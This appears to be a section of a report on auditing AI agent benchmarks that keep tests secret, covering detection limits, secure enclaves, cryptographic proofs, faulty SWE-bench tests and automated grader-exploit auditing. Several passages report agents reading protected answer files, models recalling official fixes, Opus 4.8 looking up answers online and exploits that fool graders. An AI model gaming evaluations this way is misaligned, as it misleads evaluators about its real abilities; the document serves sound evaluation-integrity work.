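If a table shows no successful accesses in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. When agents access protected material in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no access in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 runs.

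If the detector catches only a share *q* of accesses, a run produces a recorded access with probability *pq*, so the limit rises to 3/(*nq*). For example, if the detector catches 80%, the limit on the true rate after 300 clean runs is 3/(300 × 0.8) = 1.25%.

| Runs with no recorded access | Detector catches all | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 9.4% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
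| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.2% |

The operator can estimate *q* by making test accesses and counting how many the detector catches. If it catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 67%, which raises the limit for 300 runs to about 1.5%. The test accesses also have to resemble what agents do. If the detector misses every access by a certain route, *q* is zero for that route, and no number of clean runs can set a limit on how often agents use it.

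The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with ten runs each, and whether an agent reaches the answers depends almost entirely on the task, the evidence is closer to 30 runs than to 300. The limit with an 80% detector is then about 12.5%. Runs that share information aren't independent either.

### Running the audit in secure hardware

In the methods so far, the operator controls the recorder and the counting. Sometimes, though, the evaluator and the developer don't want to trust each other. The evaluator doesn't want to reveal the tests, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing arrangements for outside evaluation neglect the evaluator's privacy in particular.

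In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the benchmark and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that contains digests of the model, code and data. Anyone can check which versions produced the score without seeing them.

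Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used had no GPU.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as a GPU. It also needed a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times.

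The overhead matters less if the operator only wants to certify the access counts. The recorder's log and the counting program could go into the enclave while the model runs elsewhere on normal hardware. Everyone still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on such chips. The signed statement covers only the log that entered the enclave, so any accesses the recorder missed are still missing from the counts.

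### Proofs and encrypted records

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to verify benchmark scores for models with secret weights. The developer publishes a digest of the weights and proves that those weights produced each answer. The simplest version also reveals every answer, but a more complex one reveals only the final score. An operator could use the same approach to prove, for example, that a log with a given root contains exactly five refused requests for the grader's files.

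South and colleagues worked with small models, and proofs for larger ones were long impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Proving has since become much faster. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic's prototype proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. The prototype still uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU compute as running the model normally.

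*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. That takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they suit models with public weights. Solberg tested sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, but agent transcripts are often much longer.

Checking only random parts of a computation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds and opening each sampled part took less, while a full proof for the same model took 388 seconds. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also uses samples, and with its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Sampling is enough to catch a company that has substituted a cheaper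 model, but an agent needs only one read to get an answer, and a sample could easily miss that read.

These systems prove that a particular model produced a particular text. The proof would be valid even if the agent had just read the answer file, because such an agent produces its next command in the same way as any other.

A proof about the log itself would take much less computation. Solberg also measured the time needed to prove the hash function BLAKE3, at 2.8 microseconds per step. Hashing a log with a million 512-byte entries takes roughly 9 million steps, so proving the hashing would take about 25 seconds on similar hardware, plus the time for the rest of the proof. That seems practical for a benchmark, although none of these systems produces such a count.

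An auditor can also run calculations on records that stay encrypted. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, in which an outside service rates the safety of an agent's next tool call without being able to read it. Each rating takes 0.176 seconds, roughly 9,000 times longer than the 19 or so microseconds it takes on unencrypted data. In all 760 measurements, the encrypted calculation led to the same decision as the unencrypted one.

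SealCall doesn't count accesses, but counting requires only addition, which is among the least compute-intensive operations on encrypted data. A single operator would gain little from encrypted counting, since it can already read the log and add up the entries. It would be more useful to several operators who want to publish a joint total without showing one another their own counts. Each could encrypt its counts and send them to a service that adds them up, and only the total would be decrypted. But Luo and colleagues assume that the service follows the protocol. A dishonest service could return a validly encrypted false total, and the operators would need a separate proof of the addition to detect it.

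## What secrecy costs auditors, and ways to lower the cost

An auditor can use commitments, proofs and secure hardware to check that an operator hasn't changed the tests or miscounted the results, but not to check whether the tests were any good.

Suppose the operator of the ABS task hides its 109 inputs and their values, and one of the values is wrong. Every agent that implements slices correctly will fail that case. If the tests were public, a developer whose agent failed could find the mistake and report it. With hidden tests, the developer learns only that the agent failed. The developer can't contest the verdict without knowing what the grader expected, and can't rerun the tests to check the score.

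Secrecy also makes work for the operator, who has to maintain a separate evaluation environment, keep logs where the agent can't reach them, and find someone to read them. Everyone else has to trust the operator. If the operator is careless or favours one company's model, outsiders may never notice.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a repaired version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which found many faults that the first had missed.

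For this audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

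In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, so it probably overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the overall rate would be 16.4%. The true rate is likely to be higher, because models pass tests that are too loose, so selecting problems the model failed would miss most of those tests.

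Because the tests and fixes were public, anyone could check them, but models could also learn them. OpenAI got every leading model it tested to reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. This knowledge helps most on faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning mentioned the release in which the project had added it.

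### Whether anyone would have found the faults in a private benchmark

The operator of a private benchmark could have done the same audit, which needed only the tests, the reference solutions and the records of many runs. OpenAI was a kind of insider too, since it had put SWE-bench Verified together. But its first reviewers missed these faults even though they had also seen everything. The second audit did better partly because the engineers could tell where to look from a strong model's repeated failures.

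OpenAI also had a reason to investigate, because the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and it wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. An operator without its own model has less reason to check, because a benchmark looks good when it stays hard.

An outsider who saw only passes and failures would almost certainly have mistaken the `get_annotation` problem for a difficult one.

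SWE-Bench Pro has both public and private tasks, so it allows a nearly direct comparison. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to each task's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%).

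The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the full set. It may have benefited from loose tests, guessed an unstated requirement or found the official fix.

The private tasks probably have faults similar to those in the public ones, because both come from the same automatic method, which turns past changes to a project into problems. But OpenAI's percentages cover only the public tasks, and outsiders can't calculate them for the private ones.

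### Public design and private content

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose publishing a benchmark's design and hiding its content. The design consists of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content includes the questions, the answers, the rule for matching an output to an answer, and the formula that combines individual results into a score. They compare five existing tests.

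| Test | What it hides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Current questions | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Test images, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, results and analyses of errors |
| SEAL, run by Scale AI | Test sets | General method and types of task |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | New prompts, until users write them | Ranking method, prompts and votes |
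| HELM, from Stanford | Almost nothing, apart from some medical data | Questions, outputs and scoring code |

SEAL is the clearest example of what outsiders lose. Researchers can't repeat its results, study the cases a model got wrong, or confirm that no model had seen the questions. Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that tasks in the training data may resemble those in the benchmark, which would help Scale AI's clients even if nobody intended it. They consider NIST far more trustworthy because it has no product to sell, although it hides its data just as strictly.

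Their proposal calls for more secrecy than Kerckhoffs's principle does, because it would also hide the matching rule and the scoring formula. They point to Chatbot Arena, whose formula is public and fixed, and where Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model and published only the best. But hiding the formula wouldn't have prevented that, because a company that can test 27 versions and report one will gain from luck under any formula.

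The argument for private content rests largely on economic theory. In several models of the contest between an evaluator and the people it evaluates, hidden or random criteria make gaming less worthwhile. But Truong and colleagues also cite results showing that secrecy can make an evaluation less accurate if the evaluator misjudges what developers believe about the hidden criteria. Developers who share their results can also infer more about a fixed hidden test than those who work alone, so secrecy may favour companies with good connections.

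That last result supports the case for full openness. On this view, some people always have more access to hidden tests than others, and they are often the ones with the most to gain. Any hidden part may conceal a bias, and researchers without connections can't check or build on the work. Openness makes quick corrections possible but doesn't guarantee them (a year and a half passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit). Benchmark builders should deal with contamination by constantly adding new problems.

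This argument fails in practice for answers to tasks still in use, because an agent with web access can look up the answers, as Opus 4.8 often did on SWE-Bench Pro. New problems would help only if benchmark builders could write them faster than the answers spread. The argument is much stronger for material that does little to help an agent pass, such as the benchmark's design, most grading code and tasks no longer in use.

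### Giving the auditor separate access

An operator can give the auditor a copy of the tests, answers, grader and logs on a machine that no agent under evaluation can reach. The auditor works there after the run or before the benchmark's release.

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides access in a useful way for a related job, finding security flaws in AI agents before release. Its auditing system may read all the target's code. But to prove that a flaw is real, the system must attack the running target through the interface an outside attacker would have, without directly reading or changing protected data. A separate program, which may read that data, decides whether the attack worked.

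For the ABS task, the auditor could read the hidden tests to look for weak ones, then write a fake interpreter that exploits a weakness and submit it in the normal way. The grader's result would show whether the weakness lets a fake pass. The fake must not contain anything the auditor copied from the answers, because then its success wouldn't show that an agent that hasn't seen them could do the same.

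BenchJack, the automated auditor from Wang and colleagues, similarly limits its exploits to the information and actions a model would have during a real run. Its coding agent reads a benchmark's code, maps the points where the grader handles material from the agent under test, and searches them for eight known kinds of flaw. It then builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks, some affecting a single task and others every task.

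They also paired BenchJack with a second agent that repaired the flaws. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. That round cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Before the repairs, the share was near 100% on three of these and somewhat lower on AgentBench. Two more rounds brought it to zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

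SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after the first round. Wang and colleagues blame designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, a flaw that no patch to the grading code can fix. Automated auditing is therefore a good way to finish a benchmark that already separates the agent from the grader, but it is a poor substitute for that separation.

A zero here means that BenchJack found no more exploits, though a person or a stronger model might. A repair that rejected every submission would also bring the figure to zero, so an operator has to check after each round that correct solutions still pass. BenchJack isn't designed to find tests like the `get_annotation` one, which reject correct work. The AI agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro looked for such tests, but they were more cautious than the engineers about calling a task broken.

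An AI auditor that runs on a company's servers exposes the hidden tests to that company with every request. An operator who used Claude to audit a private benchmark would send the answers to Anthropic, whose models the benchmark may later rank. Running an open-weight model on the operator's own machines avoids this, but the auditor is somewhat weaker.

### Opening part of the benchmark

If the operator publishes the grading code and keeps the answers private, outsiders can find bugs in how the code compares answers and test it on cases they make up. But they can't tell whether the hidden answers are right, and they have to trust that the operator ran the published code.

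A public sample of tasks lets outsiders look for faulty tests and estimate how common they are. Suppose the operator publishes 50 of 500 tasks and reviewers find faults in 15. If the operator drew the 50 at random, the rate in the whole set is probably between 19% and 44%. But an operator who chooses the sample could publish only the best tasks. To prevent this, the operator can publish a cryptographic commitment to every task and let the auditor choose at random which ones to open. Each audit of 50 tasks uses up a tenth of the benchmark, since the opened tasks are no longer secret.

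The operator can also publish all the tasks once it has replaced them. Outsiders can then check the tests and old verdicts in full, and the operator can release complete transcripts and access logs because the answers in them no longer need protection. Earlier commitments show that the published tasks are the ones the operator used. But by the time someone finds a fault, companies may have already chosen models based on the scores.

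Supervised access avoids the delay by letting a few reviewers see live material under controlled conditions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that giving auditors inside AI companies more technical access improves the audit but raises the risk of a leak. Staff auditors pose less of a security risk than an outside firm but may be less independent. The paper's options include different levels of access for different reviewers, time limits, and clean rooms, which are controlled workspaces for sensitive material.

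For a benchmark, two or three reviewers in such a room could check the hidden tests, rerun the grader and read the logs. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, who would have to trust that the operator had shown them everything.

### Rescoring stored evidence

If the operator stores the evidence behind each verdict, as SplitBench does, a second program, written separately, can work out the verdict again.

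Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvOS* with tasks in which information, such as the location of a clinic appointment, changes while an agent is working. They rescored 76 stored episodes with a second scorer that shared no code with the first, and its results never contradicted the original ones.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. The 76 episodes came from scripts that tested the environment before any AI agent used it. In 15 of them, the scripts stopped without completing a booking, and the second scorer could not decide 46 individual points. The same team wrote both scorers, and both read the same archive, so an error in the archive could make both wrong.

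With AI agents, the results depended on what the team had saved. In early booking experiments with 78 counted runs, the second scorer confirmed all 32 failures but couldn't fully confirm any of the 46 successes. It could confirm a failure from a single unmet condition, but to confirm a success it had to check every condition, including that the agent had booked the nearest free slot. It couldn't check that one because nobody had saved the list of free slots. In later experiments on insurance claims, the second scorer had everything it needed in the archive and agreed with the original verdict in all 72 counted runs. An operator should therefore work out what a second scorer will need before the first run.

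Kadu and colleagues also tested whether their checks could detect corrupted evidence. They gave a Gemini agent the rules and copies of some stored runs, and it produced 39 corrupted versions. The checks caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean, while a simple comparison of the logs caught only 4. The checks also rejected 3 of 16 valid runs. The team disputes 19 of the verdicts the agent expected, so the error rates are uncertain. Still, a second scorer can accept corrupted runs and reject valid ones, and someone has to investigate when it disagrees with the first.

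The arrangements answer different parts of the auditor's question.

| Arrangement | What an auditor can check | Whom outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public grading code, private answers | Whether the grader's rules are sound | The operator, for the answers and for running that code |
| Public sample beside a hidden set | How common faulty tests are | The operator, unless the auditor chose the sample at random |
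| Publication after retirement | Tests, verdicts and the agents' conduct, but late | The operator until publication, and the recorder afterwards |
| Supervised access | Tests, verdicts and the agents' conduct | The reviewers, and the operator for showing them everything |
| Rescoring of stored evidence | Whether verdicts follow from the evidence | Whoever collected the evidence and wrote the expected answers |

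While a benchmark is in use, only supervised access lets someone outside the operator's team read detailed logs of what the agents tried to reach. A published count of access attempts is a partial substitute.

### When the developer has secrets too

An outside evaluator often has to test a model that its developer won't hand over. Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The developer may want to protect the model's weights, training data and safeguards, but the evaluator may need to know exactly which version it is testing, and sometimes needs one without safeguards. The evaluator wants to hide its test data, but the developer wants to be sure the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and may need to monitor its work to check.

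Evaluators usually reach such a model through the developer's servers, so the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep the data, but an evaluator may be unable to verify this. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set.

Isolating the grader from the agent reduces this problem. In the ABS task, the model's provider receives the instructions and whatever the agent sees in its container. If the hidden tests never enter that container, the provider doesn't receive them. The provider still receives the instructions and could practise on them before the next evaluation. If the grader is a model on a company's servers, that company also receives the rubric and any expected answers in it.

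Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and pass on only what each needs. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control. Evaluators have little power to insist on this arrangement, because most evaluations are voluntary.

Telling the developer more may also help auditors. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can often help just as much by giving the evaluator better access and information. This keeps the evaluator independent, though it may waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

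*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes access of this kind. Outside evaluators would work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research included six days at OpenAI. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

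Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer and evaluator agree on the terms in advance. The developer should grant requests for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. The evaluator should publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer may remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator should state whether the removals affect the conclusions. The developer can protect its secrets by supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out of the building.

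A benchmark operator could offer an outside reviewer much the same terms, under which the operator may remove only live test content from the report.

Embedded assessments are well suited to checking a developer's internal evaluations, where the developer is also the operator. They are less useful to evaluators who bring their own secret tests, because the developer may be able to read tests that run on its machines. Bucknall and colleagues raised this objection to earlier proposals to keep everything on the developer's servers. Secure hardware could protect both sides, but the overhead would be high for large models.

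### Measured costs

The technical overhead of secrecy is usually modest, except for secure hardware. Checking the tests takes far more labour. Public benchmarks need that work too, but outsiders may do some of it for free. The figures below come from very different systems, so they can't be added up, and none includes the time people spend reading access logs and transcripts.

| Task | Measured cost | Source |
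|---|---|---|
| Moving a task's grading out of the agent's reach | About $10 per task (median), with 22 of 202 tasks left behind | Houlamy and colleagues |
| Calculating scores outside the agent's workspace | 25–31% more running time | Atinafu and Cohen |
| Keeping a log that reveals tampering | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Running a model in secure hardware | 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors, about 48 times that of a GPU | Schnabl and colleagues |
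| Checking 138 SWE-bench Verified problems | At least 828 individual reviews by engineers | OpenAI |
| Checking 286 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 1,430 individual reviews by engineers, plus AI agents | OpenAI |
| Assessing one developer's agent monitoring on site | One person for three weeks | Charnock and colleagues |
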